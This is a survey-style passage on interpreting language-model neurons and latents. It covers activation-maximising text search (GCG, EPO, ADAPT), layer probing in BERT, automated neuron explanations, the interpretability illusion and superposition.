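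On BERT, the same method gave unpredictable results. Bäuerle and Wexler started the search from one of the ten sentences that most excited the neuron in a large collection. Sometimes the search improved on that sentence, but often the final sentence excited the neuron less than the original. Changing one word instead of the whole sentence helped, though not reliably.

They found two likely reasons. In one run, "hands" was the most exciting word for the position, but the search gave it a low weight early on and could not return to it after the temperature had fallen. It ended up choosing between the fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which excited the neuron much. In another example, the word "for" produced a high activation but the words with the most similar embeddings did not, so a gradient would be of little use in finding it.

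Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, compared how strongly optimised vectors and real words activate BERT's neurons. For each of 924 randomly chosen neurons, they optimised one vector placed between BERT's start and end markers, and also tried every word in the vocabulary in its place. The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best words. The vectors were only about 1.3 times as long as the word embeddings, so length does not explain the gap. The average cosine similarity between a vector and its nearest word was 0.124, less than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest the vector was not the word that excited the neuron most.

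Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words, but their evidence is limited. Their search used no penalty or other restriction. An unrestricted image search also produces noise that strongly excites a neuron, so the lack of restriction could explain their result, as they mention. They also tested each word in isolation, which would miss a neuron that responds to phrases. Their "neurons" were the 768 outputs of the feed-forward layer, not the units of its wider inner layer. Ghiasi and colleagues had found such narrow vectors hard to interpret in vision transformers.

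The search did recover words when it targeted many neurons at once. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues chose the 250 neurons that the word excited most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised a vector for the whole group. The word nearest to the vector was the original one in 67% of cases, but never when the groups had only ten neurons. The test is somewhat circular, because the word itself determined the group, but it shows that the method can find a word. Bäuerle and Wexler also had some success reconstructing a sentence from the activations of an entire layer, especially an early one.

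### Swapping one token at a time

Later methods stay with real tokens and replace them one by one. Trying every replacement would be slow. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, a ten-token text has 305,210 versions that differ from it in one place, and each would need its own run through the model. The gradient gives an estimate for all of them from a single run forwards and backwards:

$$\Delta a \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial e_{\text{old}}}$$

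Here $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and others published in 2023, uses these estimates to shortlist swaps. It tries a random sample of them, measures the true activation for each, keeps the text with the highest activation, and repeats the process.

The estimate assumes that the slope at the old token continues all the way to the new one, but a swap is a jump, and the slope may change on the way. Imagine a vocabulary with two-number embeddings and a neuron with the activation

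$$a(e) = 2e_1 - e_1^2 + 3e_2^2$$

The present token is "the", at $(0, 0)$, where the activation is 0 and the gradient is $(2, 0)$.

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| such | (2, 0) | +4 | 0 |
| sample | (1, 0) | +2 | +1 |
| example | (0, 1) | 0 | +3 |
| never | (−1, 0) | −2 | −3 |

The gradient ranks "such" first, although it leaves the activation unchanged, and ranks the best token, "example", third. A search that tests only the top two candidates will choose "sample". The gradient at "sample" is $(0, 0)$, so every replacement has an estimated change of 0 and the search can't rank them. Testing the top three would have found "example" immediately. Real searches therefore shortlist many tokens, often 512 per position, and use measured activations to make the final choice.

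Even with perfect estimates, swapping single tokens can fail. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing only one of them may produce nonsense that excites the neuron less than the original text, so the search never replaces the second.

### Fluent text and the "example" neuron

Texts that GCG optimises for activation alone are usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty for unlikely text:

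$$L_\lambda(t) = a(t) - \lambda H(t), \qquad H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability that a language model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. The cross-entropy $H$ is low for predictable text. It serves the same purpose as the smoothness penalty for images, but uses the language model to define an ordinary input. Twelve-token pieces of the Pile, a large text collection, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as reasonably normal text.

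The right value of $\lambda$ differs between neurons, so the algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. It starts from random twelve-token texts. At each of 300 steps it makes 32 altered copies of every text, each with one token replaced, and keeps the best text for each $\lambda$. Every 30 steps it discards all but one text, which helps it escape dead ends. It produces texts ranging from fairly natural ones with moderate activations to strange ones with high activations.

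Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron in layer 10 of the language model Pythia-12B especially closely. A natural text ending in "so for example" produced an activation of 7.34 and had a cross-entropy of 3.48. A garbled text ending in "example," produced an activation of 10.16 and had a cross-entropy of 8.16. If each text's score is its activation minus $\lambda$ times its cross-entropy, the garbled text scores higher at $\lambda = 0.1$ (9.3 against 7.0), and the natural text scores higher at $\lambda = 1$ (3.9 against 2.0).

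The neuron also responded to "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations like "ie for example" excited it strongly, which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases. But this description holds mainly for activations above 5, because many other kinds of text also excited the neuron below that level.

The search was unreliable. Across 60 runs from different random starts, the highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among texts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. A researcher who ran the search once and reached only 2.4 would have found a text at an activation level where the neuron responds to many things, and could easily have missed the neuron's connection to examples.

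The concept behind a second neuron, in layer 3, never became clear. Even the texts that excited it most combined words like "subsystem", numbered list items and the word "depending". The search found texts that activated it more strongly than any in the collection, so a strong response does not by itself make a neuron easier to name.

Thompson and colleagues compared the texts synthesised for the "example" neuron with the 64 passages that most excited it in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the neuron's activation was 1 to 1.5 higher on the synthesised texts. The researchers also optimised text for 350 random directions in the residual stream and searched 100 million tokens for each. EPO did clearly better when any text was allowed, but the passages from the Pile did slightly better when its texts were limited to a cross-entropy below 6, so EPO's advantage for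 these directions came from unusual text.

### Latents as targets

Later work mostly optimises text to excite the latents of sparse autoencoders, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) uses 205 latents from two language models. They were chosen to differ in how often they fire, how many different words excite them and whether they respond to single tokens or longer passages. The paper reports detailed results for 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B.

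They also developed two versions of EPO that can change several tokens together, which a single swap cannot. One regularly sends its best texts to GPT-4o to get more natural variants. The other, EPO-Inpainting, keeps the tokens with the highest activations and uses a second language model to rewrite most of the rest.

Ordinary EPO produced a higher peak activation than the best corpus examples for about 95% of the latents, and EPO-Inpainting did so for 96.9%. GPT-4o did so for only 17.3%, although it was given the corpus examples and a description of the latent. When the target was the average activation over the whole text instead of the peak, EPO's rate fell to 67.3% and EPO-Inpainting's to 50.0%.

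These comparisons count only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Graham and colleagues chose this range to match human writing, and cross-entropy agreed closely with people's ratings of fluency in another part of the benchmark. But the upper limit is generous. Thompson and colleagues' garbled "example" text, at 8.16, would have passed, although the cross-entropies come from different models and are not strictly comparable.

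Graham and colleagues also report activations as multiples of each latent's recorded maximum in the corpus. These multiples are less reliable than the win rates, which compare two activations of the same latent directly. No corpus example should exceed 1 on this scale, but one reaches 35 and some are negative, so the recorded maxima evidently do not match the activations measured in the experiment.

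The synthesised texts sometimes showed that a latent's published description was inaccurate. GPT-4o used a misleading description of one latent to write texts that excited it only weakly, while the texts produced by EPO showed that it responded mostly to the number "1". Another latent's corpus examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but mentions of famous people from the past excited it more.

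### ADAPT and the weak gradient

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined why these searches fail. They compared GCG, EPO, BEAST and their own method, ADAPT, on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. BEAST, which uses no gradient, builds a text token by token from the model's predictions and keeps the versions that excite the latent most at each step.

BEAST and GCG tended to fail on different latents. GCG was the best of the older methods in early layers but got worse with depth, and BEAST was slightly better in the last layers. ADAPT combines the two. It first builds starting texts as BEAST does, in three groups that initially do not compete with one another. It then swaps tokens, taking candidates from the gradient about half the time and from the model's predictions otherwise. ADAPT produced a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of the latents, EPO for 78.6% and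 BEAST for 84.0%, and its results varied less between layers.

GCG also beat EPO here, on 63.2% of the latents, whereas in *ContextBench* EPO had beaten GCG on 92.4%. The two comparisons used different rules, which explains much of the difference. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency in the scoring and gave GCG six independent attempts, while Graham and colleagues gave it one text at a time and excluded anything too unnatural, which removed most of GCG's output. EPO also ran for only 50 steps in the later comparison, compared with 300 in the original work, so its low score may partly reflect the shorter run.

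To test the gradient, Cardoso and colleagues took texts from earlier GCG runs on 50 latents and tried 128 new swaps, half from the gradient's shortlist of 1,024 tokens and half from the model's predictions. Tokens near the top of the shortlist were hardly more likely to raise the activation than those near the bottom, but they produced a disproportionate share of the largest gains. Many of the model's predictions that raised the activation had poor gradient ranks, and the worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting. The gradient is therefore somewhat informative, but a search that relies on it alone misses many good replacements, as in the small vocabulary above.

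The results also depend a good deal on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated GCG from the same starting text, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the latent's highest activation in the corpus. In 62% of cases, starting from text the model had written gave better results than starting from random tokens.

### Does fluency make the texts easier to interpret?

Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG and found that stronger penalties lowered the activations. Three people, one of them an author of the study, then rated texts for 60 latents, most of them chosen to be difficult. The ratings ran from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the corpus examples).

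With a penalty weight of 1, the texts were no easier to interpret than those of plain GCG. Ratings rose with activation, with a correlation of 0.645 for GCG. Texts that excited a latent more than any corpus example were mostly easy to interpret, even when they were ungrammatical. ADAPT's texts got significantly higher ratings than either version of GCG.

However, the raters had already read an explanation of each latent and seen its corpus examples, so they were judging whether a text fitted a known pattern, which is easier than discovering the pattern from the text. ADAPT's better ratings also do not show that fluency is unimportant, because ADAPT starts from likely text and applies a fluency penalty in its later steps. The result is good evidence only that adding a fluency penalty to GCG does not help much.

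This still contrasts sharply with images, where maximising activation without restrictions usually produces noise. One plausible reason is that tokens are themselves a restriction. An image search can change every pixel slightly, but a ten-token text allows only ten choices, each from a fixed list. When Baeumel and colleagues used free vectors instead of tokens from the list, activations rose more than thirtyfold and the inputs no longer resembled words, which fits this explanation. The fixed list that rules out ordinary gradient ascent may therefore also keep the results readable.

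### Synthesis or a search through existing text

Researchers who want to explain latents usually still start from existing text that activates them. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes recent versions in which AI agents refine the explanation step by step. Researchers start from existing text partly because a single pass through a corpus records the best examples for thousands of units, while synthesis needs a separate search for each. One synthesis run took about 200 seconds for Thompson and colleagues and 80 seconds for Cardoso and colleagues. At 80 seconds each, the 16,384 latents of one Gemma autoencoder would occupy a graphics processor for 15 days. Synthesis takes less computation for someone interested in a few units, or in a new direction for which nobody has collected examples.

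Synthesis can also find inputs that are rare in a corpus. Thompson and colleagues would have had to scan a very large collection to discover that "exmaple" excites their neuron. A corpus can also mislead. In a 2021 study of BERT, Tolga Bolukbasi and others found that the sentences that most excited a neuron suggested one concept in one collection and an unrelated concept in another.

The search can even target two latents together. With a plain sum of activations, 10 and 0 would score the same as 5 and 5, so Cardoso and colleagues used a combination that rewards balance:

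$$L(t) = \left(a_1^{0.1} + a_2^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

This gives 10 for the first pair and 5,120 for the second. For a latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, the search produced a text containing "Stark magnet", a reference to the character Tony Stark. The search never worked for some pairs, particularly when both latents respond only to specific tokens and so cannot both be highly active at the same position.

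The same freedom produces inputs that reveal little about a neuron's normal use. People don't write "for EX'd example", and a text that stacks several cues may excite the neuron through a combination never found in ordinary sentences. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) cites a 2023 study of two language models by Kervadec and others, in which optimised texts tended to activate different internal pathways from natural language. Those texts were optimised for the models' outputs, so the finding may not apply to texts optimised for single neurons. However, Geirhos and colleagues had seen a similar difference between synthesised images and photographs.

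The corpus examples that activate a neuron most strongly can be just as unrepresentative. If most of the "example" neuron's activations in ordinary text are below 5, both methods would lead to a name that fits only a small part of what it responds to. Thompson and colleagues recommend also looking at moderate activations, and suggest rewarding differences between the synthesised texts, as *Feature Visualization* did with images, but they did not test this.

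## Do the layers of language models also go from simple to abstract?

Early layers of language models seem to deal mainly with words and their neighbours, and later layers with broader content, although the last layers tend to focus on particular words again. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary text, because researchers have synthesised texts for too few neurons to compare whole layers. Some studies measure what information a whole layer contains, while others collect the passages that excite single neurons and look for a common pattern. Both suggest a progression from words to broader content, but the evidence about single neurons depends heavily on which texts the researchers used.

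### Grammar before meaning in BERT

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probes to find which layers of BERT carry different kinds of linguistic information. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict labels people have given the text, such as which words are nouns, from a network's activations. The network's weights stay fixed, so the probe can only use information that the activations already contain.

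They worked mainly with a 24-layer BERT and eight labelling tasks. For each task, they trained one probe that reads a weighted mixture of all layers and learns the weights itself. They also trained a series of probes, of which the first reads only the word embeddings (layer 0), the next also reads layer 1, and so on. If $S_\ell$ is the score of the probe that reads everything up to layer $\ell$, the gain from that layer is $\Delta_\ell = S_\ell - S_{\ell-1}$. The gains give an average depth for the task:

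$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell \ge 1} \Delta_\ell}$$

For example, scores of 60%, 80%, 85% and 90% at layers 0 to 3 give gains of 20, 5 and 5 points and an average depth of 1.5.

With both kinds of probe, parts of speech broadly came first, then phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference, for example whom "she" refers to. A 12-layer BERT showed the same general order.

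The stages overlap a lot. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, but for some tasks about meaning the probes kept improving across nearly all the layers. The order can also differ in individual sentences. In a sentence that began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked".

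An average depth can hide such cases. A task with half its examples solved at layer 1 and half at layer 23 has an average of 12, the same as a task solved entirely at layer 12. In 2022 Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined this study and a similar one, and found no conclusive evidence that BERT has separate layers for surface form, grammar and meaning. Using their own probe, which also took account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds, they found stronger regularities than those tied to depth. They disputed that depth is the best way to explain BERT's structure, but not that this structure reflects linguistic categories.

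### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that a layer contains some information in a form that a classifier can extract, but not that the network uses it. If a probe fails, the layer may still hold the information in a form the probe cannot read. Tenney and colleagues state both limits.

The labels can mislead too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the probe is trained to separate politicians' names from random words, it may just learn to recognise people. If it is trained to separate them from the names of other people, we can't tell whether it has found a representation of politicians or of politics in general.

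A probe that uses a whole layer also reveals little about single neurons, because it can combine hundreds of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limited their probes to a few neurons, sometimes to one. Other researchers used no probes and looked at the texts that activate each neuron.

### From last words to topics

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They call a feed-forward neuron's incoming weights its key and its outgoing weights its value. The key determines which texts activate the neuron, and the value is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when active.

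They chose ten neurons at random from each layer and, for each neuron, retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing noted every pattern that at least three of these beginnings shared and classified each one as shallow (a recurring word or phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic).

Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common from layer 10 on. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases". A neuron in layer 10 responded to statements that someone or something is part of a group, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows.

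Geva and colleagues also ran a test that needs no human labels. For each of 1,600 neurons, they removed the last token from the texts that excited the neuron most. This lowered the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, so neurons in the upper layers depend less on the exact last word. The test covers only one part of abstraction, because it does not compare texts with the same meaning but different wording.

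The labels are weaker evidence. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so a label like "television shows" may cover only part of what a neuron responds to. Only one student judged each neuron, so agreement between students can't be measured. The 25 texts are also a tiny and extreme sample. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so an average neuron must be active for at least a tenth of all texts, far more than a narrow topic could account for.

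### Compound words and contexts

Gurnee and colleagues examined seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They probed for more than 100 properties of text, including 21 compounds such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of either word alone. A model has to assemble such units itself because the tokens do not match them. The tokenizer splits even "Harvard" into "Har" and "vard" when no space comes before it.

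Many neurons in the early layers fired for a two-word compound but not for other pairs containing one of its words. In a larger text collection, however, these neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron, for example, responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". A researcher who saw only the 20 texts that activated it most would have missed most of this variety.

Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Suppose each of three neurons has an activation of 1 for "social security" and for a hundred other phrases, and no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other pairs of tokens they observed. Because neurons like these each respond to many phrases, early neurons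 in these language models are often hard to name individually, unlike the edge detectors in GoogLeNet's first layers.

In the middle layers, they found neurons that seem to respond to a whole context, such as French text, US patents or code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron fired on it only in Go code. Ablating a context neuron mainly worsened the model's predictions on text from that neuron's context. In the smallest model, ablating the French neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by 8%. In the largest, which has about forty times as many neurons, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

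It is hard to prove that a neuron responds only to French. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire on comments within code. Rare inputs are also a problem. In a test, one neuron distinguished the titles of scientific papers from random other tokens almost perfectly. But in the raw counts, these titles made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings.

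Neurons can respond to broad context before the middle layers. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small that depend on the surrounding text, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Some attention heads in that layer summarise the text so far, and the neurons take that summary as input.

### Explanations written by a language model

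People can label only a few hundred neurons by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote a short description based on texts that strongly activated it and the activation at each token. A second copy of GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

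An incomplete explanation can still score fairly high. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on "dog", 10 on "hammer" and 0 on eight other words. Someone who believes it detects dogs predicts 10 for "dog" and 0 for the rest. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.67, although the explanation misses half of what activates the neuron.

Most real scores were much lower. OpenAI, which published the work, reports that just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, about one in 300. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, note that scores fall with depth and give an average of 0.147 for layer 10. This seems to contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who considered early neurons the most mixed. The models differ, but the method may also contribute to the discrepancy. An early neuron that responds to particular words is easy to describe from its strongest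 examples, even if it also responds to many phrases those examples don't show.

The falling scores are therefore poor evidence that later neurons are more abstract. A neuron can score badly because it responds to an abstract property that is hard to put into words, because it responds to several unrelated things, or because GPT-4 wrote a bad explanation. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than human-written ones.

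Explanations with high scores can still mislead. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron fires on all texts that match its explanation and on no others, and whether changing the neuron has the effect the explanation implies. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. On Neuronpedia, a website that collects such explanations, one neuron in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small has four, including "numerical values related to sport scores", a number smaller than the previous one, and phrases saying what something is.

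### Why the order may rise and then turn

The studies of neurons and of whole layers fit a three-stage account. Early layers assemble tokens into words and phrases, middle layers hold general content, and late layers turn that content into a prediction of the next token. An image classifier can stay general to the end because its output is a category such as "Siberian husky", but a language model has to produce an exact word in the right language and grammatical form.

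Geva and colleagues found signs of the last stage by multiplying each neuron's outgoing weights by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. This gives the token that the neuron promotes most. They compared this token with the one that followed the text that excited the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, the share of matches rose quickly to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

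That measurement may exaggerate how suddenly prediction begins, because earlier layers may encode the same information in different coordinates, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, corrected for this. For every layer $\ell$, they trained a translation into the coordinates of the final layer:

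$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(N(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $N$ rescales the vector, and $W_U$ is the model's output matrix. Training fits only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. An older method, the logit lens, leaves both out.

With the translation, predictions improved smoothly from layer to layer in models with up to 20 billion weights. On one passage, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, but the tuned lens did. In two other models, the logit lens often returned the current token instead of a plausible next one in more than half the layers. The model's prediction of the next token therefore seems to develop throughout the network, with late layers only more specialised in prediction than earlier ones, not solely responsible for it. The translation could extract information that the model doesn't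 use. Belrose and colleagues tested this by ablating the directions that most affected the lens's predictions, and found that these also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

More recently, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared how well the vectors from each layer worked for classifying, grouping and ranking texts in 32 tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with an average advantage of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that middle layers have discarded low-level noise but have not yet specialised in the training objective.

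They also measured how evenly a layer's activations spread over different directions:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of direction $i$, computed from the similarities between tokens. Two directions with equal shares give an entropy of 0.69, while shares of 90% and 10% give 0.33. In models that predict the next token, the entropy drops markedly in the middle layers. It changes less in BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

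Transformers that generate images piece by piece showed the same drop in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than whether the input is text or images. Intermediate layers also did best in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, so attention isn't necessary for that result. Most of these models were ready-made and differ in other ways too, but the results make it less likely that text or attention alone explains the turn.

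A layer can sort texts well without being abstract in the sense used here, which requires similar activations for different wordings of the same content. Comparing languages comes closer to testing for this. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study of multilingual models in which correlations between languages rose until about three quarters of the way through the network and then fell. One would expect this if the models moved away from the input language and later prepared words in the output language. Like the results of Skean and colleagues, these findings are about whole layers and don't show whether single neurons follow the same pattern.

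### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Most evidence about single neurons still comes from the texts that excite them most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much this evidence can depend on the choice of texts. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three collections, but the three meanings had nothing obvious in common. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most excited it were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

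To see how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people judge sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for single neurons, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Across four text collections, they counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

This happens partly because BERT gives similar vectors to sentences with similar content, and each collection covers only a narrow range of content. Suppose each sentence has coordinates $(x_1, x_2)$ and the neuron's activation is $x_1$. In one collection, questions about songs lie near $(3, 5)$ and questions about cooking near $(1, 5)$. In another, historical events lie near $(3, -5)$ and sports reports near $(1, -5)$. The neuron seems to detect songs in the first collection and history in the second. The top sentences share a theme because they lie close together, and the theme may have little to do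 with what $x_1$ encodes. Bolukbasi and colleagues add that people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. Some of their judges found patterns much more often than other judges did.

Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the vector for a special token in BERT's last layer, not neurons inside a feed-forward layer. These coordinates have no special status, so random directions unsurprisingly did as well, with patterns in 27 of 33 sets. The illusion may be weaker for feed-forward neurons, but Geva and colleagues used text from only one source, Wikipedia, and had people label the strongest examples in much the same way. The illusion may also affect semantic labels more than shallow ones. If upper layers place texts on the same topic close together, a neuron's top examples could share a topic even if the neuron doesn't detect it, which would make these layers look more abstract than they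 are.

Some neurons in BERT keep part of their meaning across collections. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, and this held in all four collections. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show such a trend in a single collection, and far fewer would in all four. However, a short list of the sentences that activate a neuron most is a poor way to find such neurons.

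### How stable is an explanation?

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) treat the choice of data as a statistical problem. Explaining a neuron means searching for a label that matches it, much as training a network means searching for one that matches human labels, so they use learning theory to calculate how far the best label on a limited dataset may fall short of the best label overall.

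Suppose the match is the share of inputs on which the neuron and the concept agree. With $n$ random inputs and $|C|$ candidate concepts, the measured and true match differ by at most

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for all concepts at once, with probability $1 - \delta$. The chosen concept is then at most $2r$ worse than the best one. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 5 percentage points. If the researcher measures how often the concept is present when the neuron fires, only those inputs count. With 500 of them, the possible shortfall grows to 21 points.

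Yan and colleagues also repeat the search on many random resamples of the data. This gives a set of candidate concepts, rather than a single label, with a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. A large set means the data don't determine which concept is right.

They worked with vision models. The same calculation could apply to text, but it assumes that the inputs are a random sample of the kind of text the researcher cares about. A hundred thousand Quora questions could give a stable label for neuron 221, but resampling them would never reveal its response to historical events on Wikipedia. The method therefore addresses the uncertainty of small samples but not the main cause of the illusion, which was that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an explanation on several different collections.

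### No agreed scale for text

Researchers who study image networks broadly agree on a scale from edges and textures to parts and objects. This imperfect scale roughly follows size, since parts contain edges and objects contain parts, and people can mark the pixels that belong to each feature. Researchers who study language models have no such agreed scale. Tenney and colleagues order linguistic tasks, Geva and colleagues separate phrases from topics, and Gurnee and colleagues compare compounds with contexts. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes a similar problem in studies of whole layers, which use probes, similarity scores, blocks of layers or geometric quantities as their unit of analysis.

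These scales can give different results for the same neuron. The table shows how each neuron should respond if the four labels are accurate. Nobody has measured these responses directly.

| Label | Layer | Needs wider context? | Same response to a paraphrase? | Same response to a translation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text ending in "substitutes" | 1 of 16 | No | No | No |
| Commonwealth English | First | Yes | Only in Commonwealth English | No |
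| French | Middle | Yes | Only in French | No |
| Television shows | 16 of 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If "abstract" means that a neuron uses a wide context, the French neuron and the first-layer Commonwealth English neuron are both abstract. Neither is abstract if the word means responding to content rather than wording. For example, translating a French text into another language would switch the French neuron off. The "example" neuron in Pythia-12B fits this second definition better, since it also responded to the Spanish "ejemplo".

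Neurons that respond to grammar make the comparison even harder. Gurnee and colleagues found one that fires on passive verbs, whatever the verbs mean. It depends less on the exact wording than a neuron for television shows does, but it also doesn't depend on the topic. Rephrasing a sentence in the active voice should stop it from firing, even though the new sentence would describe the same event.

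## Is the single neuron the right unit to read in a transformer?

A neuron that fires for both "prime factors" and "International Coven" has no clear place on any scale from simple to abstract. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Language models seem to have many polysemantic neurons, possibly because a model stores each concept in a combination of neurons. Many researchers have therefore turned from neurons to learned directions, but recent results suggest that single neurons are worth re-examining.

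### Five concepts in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store five features in two numbers and recover them. A feature here is a property that an input either lacks or has to some degree. When most features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

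Suppose the five features are topics and the two numbers are neurons:

| Topic | Direction | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| France | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Chess | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Tax | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Jazz | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Among texts on a single topic, those about dogs activate the first neuron most, but its activation is also 0.31 for France and for jazz. The second neuron responds most to France, but its activation is also 0.59 for chess. A researcher who looked only at each neuron's strongest input would label them a dog neuron and a France neuron, and would miss chess, tax and jazz.

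The network can still recover the topics. It compares the pair of numbers $h$ with each topic's direction $w_i$, subtracts a small constant and sets negative results to zero:

$$\hat{f}_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot h - 0.31)$$

For a text about dogs, the comparisons give 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. After the subtraction, only the value for dogs is above zero, at 0.69. The method fails when topics appear together. A text about dogs and chess gives $(1, 0) + (-0.81, 0.59) = (0.19, 0.59)$. A text about France at 62% strength gives the same result, so no later calculation can tell the two apart.

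Such collisions matter less if the features are rare. If each topic appears independently in 10% of texts, two or more appear together in about 8% of texts, compared with 81% if each topic appears in half of them. A layer with thousands of neurons also has room for far more features than this example, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

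Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far their results apply to real networks. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that nobody has measured how much superposition contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model. The three neurons that together identified "social security" in a Pythia model are consistent with superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons.

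### Why a concept might line up with a neuron

Superposition makes concepts less likely to align with single neurons, but a nonlinearity can have the opposite effect. Suppose two concepts lie on the axes of two neurons, at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero leaves them unchanged. If the same concepts lie 45 degrees off the axes, at $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, the second becomes $(0, 0.71)$. The angle between them shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees, which makes them harder for later layers to separate. Keeping concepts on the axes can therefore help a network wherever a nonlinearity acts on each number separately, as in a feed-forward layer. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis, and stress that a privileged basis makes alignment plausible but does not guarantee it.

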